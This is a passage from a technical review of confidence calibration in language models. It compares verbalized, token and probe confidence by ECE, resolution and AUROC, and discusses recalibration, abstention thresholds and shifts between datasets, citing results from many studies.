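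Estimates of resolution can depend heavily on the method. Foulley split the Brier score for forecasts of 384 Champions League football matches in three ways, using fixed-width bins, bins with equal numbers of matches, and isotonic regression. For home wins, which the model predicted fairly well, resolution was 0.064 with either kind of bin and 0.073 with isotonic regression. For draws, which it predicted poorly, resolution was 0.0036 with fixed-width bins, 0.0058 with equal-count bins and 0.0125 with isotonic regression. The highest value is more than three times the lowest, although the forecasts and results were the same. Weak channels are therefore the hardest to compare by resolution, and the same estimator should be used for both channels.

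### What the split has shown about language models

Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) made early use of the split for verbalized confidence in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*. They tested 17 prompts on 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, using ten question sets. The best prompt for larger models asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, listed possible sources of uncertainty and gave five examples. It mainly improved the level of the scores, bringing the average gap between confidence and accuracy down to 7% but raising resolution only marginally. Resolution was generally low because most models gave similar scores to most answers.

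Yang, Tsai and Yamada measured how informative the scores were mainly by the variance of the raw scores, which equals resolution when the scores are perfectly calibrated but can differ from it otherwise. In the running example, verbalized confidence has a higher raw variance than token confidence (0.010 versus 0.002) but a lower resolution. The larger models in their experiments had an ECE of around 0.1, so a wider spread of scores did not necessarily mean better discrimination.

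*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* provides a real counterpart to the running example. A small open model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 10,705 questions, nearly all about short passages of text. The table compares four channels with a constant score. The trained predictor reads the model's internal state, and the judge is the same model grading the answer in a separate call. The last column gives each channel's Brier score after recalibration.

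| Channel | Calibration term | Resolution | Raw Brier score | Recalibrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Token | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Judge | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Verbalized | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

By raw Brier score, the trained predictor is no better than the constant. It has the highest resolution, but its confidence was too low, and the two effects cancel. After recalibration it has the best score, and the channels follow the order of their resolutions. Token confidence beats verbalized confidence both before and after, so the reversal in the running example is possible but not inevitable. (Verbalized confidence came from a separate set of answers with slightly different accuracy, which makes its row a little less comparable.)

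*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares verbalized confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions. Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but only half the resolution, 0.032 against 0.064. Sampling agreement had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, because both calibration terms were below 0.01 and the difference in resolution was larger. When researchers recalibrate before computing the split, the recalibration method affects what resolution measures.

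The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and task, and the scores had been recalibrated separately for each combination. This can create resolution where a channel has none. If a channel gives every answer the same score, separate recalibration turns that score into each task's accuracy. With one task at 90% accuracy and an equally large one at 30%, the pooled resolution is 0.09, although the channel cannot rank any two answers within a task. Some of the resolution that Ghosh and colleagues measured for both channels may therefore reflect differences in difficulty.

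In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, attempt questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven aspects of each attempt from 1 to 10. These included the model's confidence, the effort it said it had spent and its ability to solve the task. The researchers reversed the effort ratings because they assumed that more effort means a lower chance of success. The table averages their results over the 12 models.

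| Rating | Calibration term, standard tasks | Resolution, standard tasks | Calibration term, hard tasks | Resolution, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |

Effort had the best average calibration and resolution. On the hard tasks, it had higher resolution than confidence in all 12 models. On the standard tasks, it did so in all but two, one of which was the GPT model.

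The resolution result is more convincing than the calibration result. A rating from 1 to 10 is not a probability, so the researchers rescaled each set of ratings to make the lowest 0 and the highest 1. If a model's confidence ratings range from 7 to 10, a 7 becomes 0. But if even one answer is rated 1, every 7 becomes 0.67. One unusual rating can therefore change the calibration term greatly while hardly affecting resolution.

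Resolution also has a weakness here, because it is the same whether high effort goes with wrong answers or right ones. In the smallest models, effort ratings did not reliably fall as the other ratings rose, so the assumption behind reversing the effort ratings is doubtful for those models. AUROC, which does depend on direction, supports the main finding that effort and ability were usually better than confidence at predicting failure. The results pool tasks of different difficulty, so part of the advantage could come from recognizing hard tasks. However, Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for outside ratings of task difficulty and found that effort and ability remained largely predictive.

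## Calibrated confidence that cannot guide abstention

The verbalized channel in the running example is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Real channels may have the same problem when their confidence is close to the model's average accuracy on every question, or varies only within a narrow band. A recalibration function may also cause it by pulling a weak signal toward the average.

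### Confidence close to the average

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found that stated confidence was nearly constant in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. For each photograph of a dish, the model chose the dish's name from four options and stated its confidence. Ferdous used 100 clean photographs and 18 degraded versions of each, with faults such as blur, compression and poor light. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions.

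On the clean photographs the model was right 99% of the time, so a score near 0.90 was only about 0.09 too low. Temperature scaling with a fitted temperature of 0.50 doubled the log-odds of every score, which turned 0.90 into 0.988 and cut ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. But the scores were no better at identifying wrong answers than before. When Ferdous applied the same temperature to photographs so dark that accuracy was 22%, ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756, because the adjustment raised scores that were already too high.

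Token confidence, here the mean probability of the answer's tokens, usually ranked the same answers much better than stated confidence did. On heavily downscaled photographs, where 8% of answers were wrong, its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence. On clean photographs the figures were 0.92 and 0.49, but they rest on about one wrong answer. On the darkest photographs, neither channel ranked answers well.

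### Confidence within a narrow band

If a channel is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy of any group of answers chosen by score equals the group's average confidence. So no threshold can select a group of answers with accuracy above the channel's highest score. Verbalized confidence in the running example never exceeds 0.70, so its selective risk can't fall below 30%.

The spread of the scores also determines how far apart right and wrong answers are on average. For a perfectly calibrated channel,

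mean confidence of right answers − mean confidence of wrong answers = variance of confidence / (acc × (1 − acc)).

The variance is the channel's resolution, so the right-hand side is the scaled resolution from the previous section. In the running example it is 0.01 / 0.24, or 0.042, which is the difference between the average verbalized confidence of right answers (0.617) and wrong ones (0.575).

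This limit applies only to calibrated scores. Uncalibrated scores in a narrow band can still discriminate perfectly, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.99 and 0.98.

Ghosh and colleagues measured a verbalized channel with a low ceiling of this kind. Their Qwen2.5 models chose one of five labels, from certain to no idea, which the researchers mapped to probabilities and recalibrated. Only 28% of the answers were right, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.50. A system that followed those scores would answer nothing unless the penalty for abstaining was at least half the penalty for an error.

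When the models were asked for a number instead of a label, their scores fell in a different narrow band. Across the full experiment, 13,121 of 15,000 replies gave a confidence of 90 or higher. The models could also choose to answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had given a confidence of at least 90.

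### Recalibrating a weak signal

If a model's answers are about equally accurate at every confidence level, recalibration gives them all nearly the same score. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for half of its answers, of which 62% are right, and 70% for the other half, of which 58% are right. Recalibration changes the scores from 0.95 and 0.70 to 0.62 and 0.58. ECE falls from 0.225 to 0, but AUROC stays at 0.52.

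Platt scaling, a common method, does this with a smooth function. It fits a slope a and an offset b to labelled answers:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

If the old scores contain little information about correctness, the best slope is close to zero. Every answer then gets nearly the same score, which is set by the offset b and is close to the overall accuracy. Temperature scaling has a slope but no offset, so flattening the scores pulls them toward 0.5 instead. It cannot calibrate a model that is right less than half the time and whose scores are always above 50%.

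*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemma 3 1B was right on 25.5% of the ARC questions, about chance level. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030, but AUROC was only 0.516. Across all 22 combinations of model and dataset, AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655. Isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one, a constant score.

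Shen then looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate below 20% with 95% confidence, and found them in three of the 22 combinations. In two of the three, the model was right on more than 80% of all the test questions, so it could have met the limit by answering everything, without using its stated confidence. Of the 19 combinations with accuracy below 80%, only Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA yielded a threshold, and it answered 43.6% of the questions with an error rate of 14.2%. Thresholds were hard to find partly because discrimination was weak, but also because Shen had only 200 labelled questions per dataset and used a strict test, which rejected Gemma 3 12B on ARC even though the model was right 89.2% of the time.

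Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, argue that recalibration itself narrows the range of confidence scores. They asked eight models to rate texts for qualities such as politeness, and counted a rating as right if it was close enough to the human one. For Qwen2.5-7B, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of stated confidence across nine datasets from 0.441 to 0.033. They observed that recalibrated scores tend to bunch near the overall accuracy, called this "resolution collapse", and concluded that recalibration had destroyed the scores' ability to discriminate.

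Platt scaling with any positive slope, however small, preserves the order of the scores, and Shen proves that AUROC and the risk-coverage curve then stay the same. If the scaled scores bunch together, the signal was already weak before scaling. Isotonic regression, by contrast, can lose some information because it merges score levels.

Wang, Deng and Yang recommend temperature scaling because it keeps the order of the scores, but Platt scaling did better in their results. For the same model's stated confidence, the Brier score was 0.251 after temperature scaling and lower, at 0.215, after Platt scaling. Scoring every answer 0.5 gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25, so temperature scaling had probably moved most of the scores close to 0.5.

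Recalibrating each dataset separately can also make weak channels seem to agree. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, raw stated confidence correlated at only 0.086 with a probe of the models' internal states. Recalibrating each model-task pair separately raised the correlation to 0.83, mostly because both scores then reflected how hard each task was.

### What an uninformative channel saves

If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining, Chow's rule is to answer only when confidence is at least 0.8. In the running example, a system using verbalized confidence therefore abstains on all 20 questions. Its average penalty is 0.2, the same as for a system that has no confidence score and never answers.

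The table extends the comparison to other abstention costs. It uses token confidence after recalibration, with scores of 0.90 and 0.30.

| Cost of abstaining | Always answer | Never answer | Verbalized | Token, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Verbalized confidence beats both fixed policies only when the penalty for abstaining is between 0.3 and 0.5, and it reduces the expected loss per question by at most 0.05. Token confidence beats them for penalties between 0.1 and 0.7 and reduces the loss by up to 0.15. Averaged over all penalties from 0 to 1, the reduction is half the channel's resolution, so it is 0.005 for verbalized confidence and 0.045 for token confidence.

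### Four models on SimpleQA

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues measured both channels on the same answers. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 difficult factual questions. They made the questions multiple choice by having another model write three wrong options for each, one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. They used 1,000 questions for recalibration and another 1,000 for the measurements.

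Their token confidence is the probability of the chosen option's number, after temperature scaling. For verbalized confidence, the researchers used a separate prompt to show the model the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase was listed with a probability range 0.1 wide, and the researchers used the midpoint as the score. They then mapped the midpoints to accuracies with isotonic regression.

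| Model | Accuracy | Verbalized ECE, raw | Verbalized ECE, recalibrated | Token ECE, recalibrated | Verbalized AUROC | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

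After recalibration, verbalized confidence has the lower ECE in all four models, and token confidence has the higher AUROC in all four, by 0.10 to 0.20. The ECE comparison favors verbalized confidence somewhat, because isotonic regression is much more flexible than temperature scaling. (The paper's text gives the lowest recalibrated ECE as 0.005, but its table has 0.001 for GPT-4o.)

The effect of these AUROCs on abstention is easier to see if we simplify the GPT-4o result and give each channel only two levels. Verbalized confidence would have an AUROC of 0.546 if its upper level contained 54.6% of the right answers and 45.4% of the wrong ones. At GPT-4o's overall accuracy, 68% of the answers in the upper level would then be right, compared with 59% in the lower level. For token confidence, the upper level would contain 74.6% of the right answers and 25.4% of the wrong ones, giving accuracies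 of 84% and 37%. A system that needs 80% accuracy could therefore use the upper token level, but neither verbalized level.

The token AUROCs are less certain than the table suggests. The paper gives different values in its main text (0.90 for GPT-4o) and its supplement (0.81 to 0.89 for the other three models), and does not explain why they differ from the table. Kumaran and colleagues also assume that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, which is not always true with four options. Scaling reordered some answers here, since the rank correlations between verbalized and token confidence ranged from 0.17 to 0.47 before scaling and from 0.23 to 0.51 after it. The AUROC of the unscaled token probabilities may therefore differ from the table. Neither problem suggests that verbalized confidence was the better channel.

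Verbalized confidence did help predict which questions the models would decline. When the researchers asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining, adding verbalized confidence to token confidence and several other predictors improved the prediction in all four models. But the models did not necessarily decline the right questions. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy rose only from 63.7% when it had to answer everything to 69.1% on those it chose to answer. Verbalized confidence may partly reflect a model's commitment to its answer, an idea that Kumaran tests in later work.

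### The early case for verbalized confidence

Ferdous credits Tian and colleagues with making verbalized confidence the default in much of the later work on vision-language models. Their main claim in 2023 was about calibration. They knew that ECE ignores discrimination, so they also reported the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage, where higher is better.

One of their methods resembles recalibration. The model describes its confidence with a phrase, and the researchers replace each phrase with the accuracy of the answers that received it in four fifths of the data. They then test these values on the remaining fifth. The table compares this and other verbal methods with answer probabilities estimated from ten samples. Verbalized confidence has better calibration but a smaller area under the curve in the first two rows, and is better on both measures in the other four.

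| Model and dataset | Verbal method | ECE, verbal | ECE, sampled | Area, verbal | Area, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, SciQ | Phrases, held-out accuracies | 0.019 | 0.266 | 0.590 | 0.707 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | One guess | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Best of four guesses | 0.054 | 0.140 | 0.896 | 0.869 |
| Claude 2, TriviaQA | Best of two guesses | 0.049 | 0.089 | 0.918 | 0.882 |
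| GPT-4, SciQ | Phrases, survey values | 0.148 | 0.219 | 0.835 | 0.820 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | One guess | 0.350 | 0.445 | 0.622 | 0.462 |

The Llama result is the clearest case of calibration without much information. After temperature scaling, the phrases and the sampled probabilities had nearly equal Brier scores (0.236 and 0.243), but the sampled probabilities still had a much higher ECE (0.189 against 0.042). If the two methods were about equally accurate, the sampled probabilities must have had higher resolution to offset their worse calibration.

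These rows come from different prompts, so they don't show which outcome is typical. A fairer count uses only the prompt that asks for one guess and a numerical probability. Across the 15 combinations of five models and three datasets, verbalized confidence had both the better ECE and the larger area in seven, only the better ECE in five, and only the larger area in one, and it was worse on both in two. Choosing by ECE would therefore have picked the channel with the smaller area in six of the 15.

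The areas under the curves also rise with accuracy, and the sampling and verbal methods chose their answers differently, so comparing the areas does not compare the confidence scores alone. Ten samples also produce many tied scores, which makes the area depend on how the researchers drew the curve. Either problem could partly explain the Llama and Claude 1 gaps, as well as the verbal wins.

### Estimating the accuracy of a batch

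A calibrated channel that cannot rank answers can still estimate how many of them are right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that the average confidence of calibrated scores is the expected accuracy. If the verbalized channel in the running example scored 1,000 independent answers in the same proportions, its average confidence would be 0.6, and about 570 to 630 answers would be right in 95% of such batches. That estimate could be enough to decide whether a model is accurate enough for a task or how much human checking to plan for.

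The estimate works only if the new questions resemble those on which the channel was calibrated. A constant score is just the accuracy measured on the earlier questions. On Ferdous's darkest photographs, average confidence implied 87% accuracy, but actual accuracy was 22%. The reasoning model that Wang, Luo and colleagues trained with a calibration reward had a milder form of this problem. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, two sets of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

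Some channels do respond to a change of dataset. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two datasets that Tian and colleagues tested, but the drop in confidence was too small. With the survey values as the phrases' probabilities, GPT-4 still had an ECE of 0.241 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.051 on TriviaQA.

### Recognizing an uninformative channel

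The simplest check is to plot separate histograms of the exact scores for right and wrong answers. If both have a single spike at the same value, no recalibration can separate them. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats such a spike at the top of the scale as a failure of validity, not of calibration, because the order of the answers is already lost when the model states its confidence. The usual reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against binned confidence, may not reveal the problem. On Ferdous's clean photographs, the diagrams for stated and token confidence looked alike. However, a narrow histogram is only a warning, because uncalibrated scores that are close together can still discriminate well.

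Resolution shows whether differences between scores correspond to differences in accuracy, but it should be compared with the amount that chance would produce. With ten phrases, 1,000 answers and GPT-4o's accuracy, the formula from the previous section gives about 0.002 for random scores. The two-level version of GPT-4o's verbalized confidence has a true resolution of 0.0018, so chance would account for at least half of the resolution a researcher measured with ten phrases. The token version has a resolution of 0.053. A researcher can find the noise level without a formula by shuffling the scores among the answers many times and recomputing resolution each time.

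The risk-coverage curve shows the same weakness in terms an operator can use. If the error rate at 50% coverage is close to the rate at full coverage, the channel is of little use for deciding when to abstain. In the two-level GPT-4o example, answering only the questions in the upper level lowers the error rate from 36% to 32% with verbalized confidence and to 16% with token confidence.

A constant score equal to the overall accuracy is a useful baseline for all of these checks. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, includes it in an analysis of 588 questions with a base rate of 5.95%. The constant had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.0560. The study's recalibrated score had a worse ECE, 0.003 or 0.015 depending on the recalibration method, but it improved the Brier score to 0.0519 and lowered selective risk from 0.0615 to 0.0373.

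## Miscalibrated confidence that guides abstention well

Token confidence in the running example is poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.345, but it ranks right answers above wrong ones much more reliably than the calibrated verbalized scores do. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an extreme case. A leading model estimated its probability of solving each of 87 mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 0.617, but it solved only nine problems (10%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every problem a probability of 0.5.

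| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC was 0.714, although nine successes are too few to measure it precisely. Someone who tried only the 26 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.70 would have obtained six of the nine solutions.

### How a distorted scale keeps its order

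Suppose every answer with a true chance p of being right gets the score g(p), where g is a strictly increasing function. Any threshold on the scores then accepts the same answers as some threshold on the true chances. For example, a uniformly overconfident channel might add 2 to the log-odds of every answer, turning true chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into scores of 0.65, 0.88 and 0.97. All three scores are too high, but an operator who wants answers at least 80% likely to be right only has to set the threshold at 0.97 instead of 0.80.

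Real distortions are less regular. Xi and colleagues sorted 1,000 TriviaQA questions by Qwen3-14B's stated confidence, averaged over ten answers per question, and divided them into ten groups of 100. Accuracy rose at every step from the lowest-confidence group to the highest. The table shows six of the groups.

| Group | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.803 | 0.331 |
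| 4 | 0.907 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.938 | 0.891 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Across the ten groups, the model's scores range only from 0.68 to 0.99, while its accuracy ranges from 14% to 99%. A reader would hardly notice the difference between 0.91 and 0.94, but accuracy rises from 55% to 89% between those two groups. Seven of the ten groups have an average score above 0.90, so bins 0.1 wide would hide most of these differences in accuracy. Averaging over ten answers also removes noise, so a single stated score is less informative than the table suggests.

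### Two reasoning models on factual questions

The table comes from a larger experiment with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two open models that reason at length before they answer. Each model received 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets and answered each question ten times. The prompt asked for a short answer followed by a score from 1 to 100. Another model graded the answers, and people who checked 199 of its grades found one error.

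Xi and colleagues compared the stated scores with token confidence, here the mean probability of the answer's tokens, and with a linear probe. The probe is a logistic regression that reads the model's internal activations just before the answer begins and predicts whether the answer will be right. The researchers fitted it on answers to 10,000 other TriviaQA questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

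| Dataset | Accuracy | Verbalized ECE | Verbalized AUROC | Token ECE | Token AUROC | Probe ECE | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.251 | 0.636 | 0.015 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.812 | 0.689 | 0.724 | 0.014 | 0.913 |
| NQ-Open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.705 | 0.500 | 0.557 | 0.078 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.627 | 0.897 | 0.477 | 0.075 | 0.704 |

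On EntityQuestions, verbalized confidence had almost the same AUROC as the running example's token confidence and an even worse ECE. It was useful for abstention, but the probe did better on both measures, though it requires access to the model's internals. Token confidence did worse than verbalized confidence throughout, probably because a model that has settled on an answer in its reasoning writes it with near certainty.

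Some overconfident scores also ranked answers poorly. On SimpleQA, Ministral's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.761 and an AUROC of 0.531, so it was miscalibrated and barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

The Brier score shows how much of the error on EntityQuestions was repairable.

| Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty |
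|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.455 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 |
| Probe | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 |

The raw verbalized scores were far worse than a constant, which would have scored 0.207, but recalibration could bring them down to about 0.167. The three verbalized terms add up to 0.464 instead of 0.455 because binning leaves a remainder. The uncertainties differ because about 10% of the answers had no readable stated score, and nearly all of those were wrong. Restricting the comparison to questions with enough readable scores hardly changed the result.

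The probe was much weaker at ranking different answers to the same question. Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to 1,019 of the questions. Within each of these questions, the probe ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.637 for the answer's frequency among the ten samples and 0.596 for verbalized confidence. When the researchers drew 32 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the one with the highest probe score, it was right for 77.8% of questions, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of questions. The probe mainly distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't, which is enough for deciding when to abstain.

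Neither channel reliably detected consistent mistakes. In another test, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the options in four different orders. On questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer regardless of order, its stated confidence averaged 0.89 and the probe's score averaged 0.67.

### One temperature for a preference-tuned model

In a well-known early fix for miscalibrated confidence, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) divided an RLHF model's logits by the same temperature, 2.5, in all three evaluations. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.90 to 0.71.

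Reinforcement learning may make a model behave like the original model at a lower temperature. If that is its only effect, raising the temperature should reverse it. The same temperature worked for all three evaluations, which supports this explanation better than three separately fitted temperatures would have.

This repair needs labelled answers and has only one parameter, and later work examined both limits. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit the temperature without labelled answers by matching the tuned model's confidence to that of its pre-trained version. They use only questions on which the two models agree, because questions on which they disagree push the temperature too high and make the tuned model underconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calls temperature scaling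 a strong baseline but argues that one parameter cannot handle changes in the kind of question.

### Fitting a function or choosing a threshold

An operator with labelled answers can recalibrate the confidence scores, or leave them unchanged and look for a good abstention threshold. In both cases, the labelled answers should come from the same prompt and the same kind of question as in deployment. The operator sets some of them aside for a final test and uses the rest to recalibrate the scores or choose the threshold.

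The operator repairs the scale by fitting one of the functions described earlier: temperature scaling, Platt scaling (a logistic function) or isotonic regression. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) choose the parameters that minimize log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the score assigned to the actual outcome.

The choice of function matters in the running example. Suppose abstaining has a loss of 0.2 and an error has a loss of 1. Under Chow's rule, the system should then answer when it is at least 80% likely to be right. The table shows the results of fitting each function to the token scores and applying the rule.

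| Token scores | Upper ten | Lower ten | ECE | Decision | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.345 | Answer all twenty | 0.40 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.240 | Answer none | 0.20 |
| Platt scaling or isotonic regression | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | Answer the upper ten | 0.15 |

All three rows have the same AUROC. Only 30% of the lower ten answers are right, so their scores need to fall below 0.5, but temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling can move them, with a slope of 1.27 and an offset of −3.64. It maps a raw score of 0.981 to an 80% chance of being right.

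The operator could have reached the same decision without fitting a function, by calculating the same three costs from the risk-coverage curve and setting the threshold between 0.90 and 0.99. This is simpler and assumes nothing about the shape of the distortion, but the operator has to repeat it whenever the cost of abstaining changes, while a fitted function gives the right decision whatever that cost is.

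Recalibration has worked well on real scores. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), the highest option probability of the small model Qwen3-0.6B had an ECE of 0.181. A logistic function of the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, reduced the ECE to 0.032 on the half of the questions not used for fitting. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports one case where temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the ECE of Qwen3.5-4B's verbalized confidence from 0.093 to 0.144, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.007. The paper attributes the increase to the small number of distinct scores. But Platt scaling worked on the same scores, so temperature scaling's lack of an offset may be the better explanation.

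Rescaled confidence scores can be awkward to threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* fitted a temperature of about 47.9 to stated confidence on MedQA, a set of medical questions, which compressed scores between 0.5 and 1 to between 0.50 and 0.62. A threshold of 0.8 would then reject every answer, even though the ranking of answers by confidence had not changed.

Operators who have an error limit instead of a cost need a margin for chance, which Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm provides. *COIN* (2025) works in a similar way, picking the threshold that keeps the most answers while an upper bound on the error rate stays within the limit. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest true error rate r at which e or fewer errors among n accepted answers would still have probability δ:

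Σ C(n, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to e.

With 30 errors in 200 accepted answers, the observed error rate is 15% and the 95% upper bound is just under 20%. The running example has one error in ten accepted answers, which gives an upper bound of 39%, so its twenty answers could not justify a limit of 20%.

The bound holds for one threshold chosen in advance. If an operator tries fifty thresholds and keeps the best, that threshold may have done well by chance. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans thresholds this way, so it claims no guarantee and relies on separate test data. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves a guarantee that covers the search if the list of thresholds is fixed beforehand. A standard correction is to divide δ by the number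 of thresholds. With or without a correction, the operator should apply the chosen threshold once to the held-out answers and report coverage and error rate with intervals.

Some accuracy targets can't be met even with perfect ranking. If a share p of all answers is right and the system must answer a share c of the questions, at most p/c of the answers it gives can be right. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) applies this limit to the diagnosis of rare diseases. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores were badly overconfident but had an AUROC of 0.90. However, so few of its diagnoses were right overall that at 10% coverage, at most 43% could be right. Checking this limit before recalibrating can save unnecessary work.

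### When the questions change

A function or threshold fitted on one set of questions can fail on another, even if the channel ranks both equally well. The simplest cause is a change in accuracy. Suppose that right answers keep the same distribution of scores, and so do wrong ones, but the share of right answers changes. AUROC stays the same, while the chance of being right at every score shifts by a constant:

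new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of new accuracy − log-odds of old accuracy.

If accuracy in the running example falls from 60% to 30%, a recalibrated token score of 0.90 now corresponds to a 72% chance of being right, and one of 0.30 to 11%. The old threshold accepts 31% of the answers, 28% of which are wrong, and the average loss per question is 0.225. Answering nothing would reduce the loss to 0.20, although the system's AUROC is still 0.8125.

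Xi and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they fitted isotonic regression to Qwen's verbalized confidence on TriviaQA and applied it to the other three datasets. On new TriviaQA questions, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013. On the other datasets, where accuracy was much lower, average ECE fell only from 0.542 to 0.274. AUROC on those datasets was 0.715 before and 0.714 after.

Their probe had the opposite problem on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where its scores were too low. Qwen answered 94% of these problems correctly, compared with 73% of the TriviaQA questions. The probe's ECE was 0.398, mostly because of the low scores, but it still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864. Verbalized confidence on the same answers had an ECE of 0.045 because its scores were high and nearly every answer was right, but its AUROC was only 0.638. Choosing the channel with the lower ECE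 would have selected the one that was worse at finding errors.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) measured how such a change affects abstention. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, which draws on the Natural Questions dataset. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0, so answering had a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded τ. The researchers tested τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85.

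The confidence score came from a self-check, in which the model judged whether its answer was true. This score was recalibrated with a logistic function fitted on 500 TriviaQA questions, and the same function was used on NQ-Open. A separate selector was trained on 8,000 labelled answers and recalibrated in the same way. The table gives the average payoff per question over the two values of τ.

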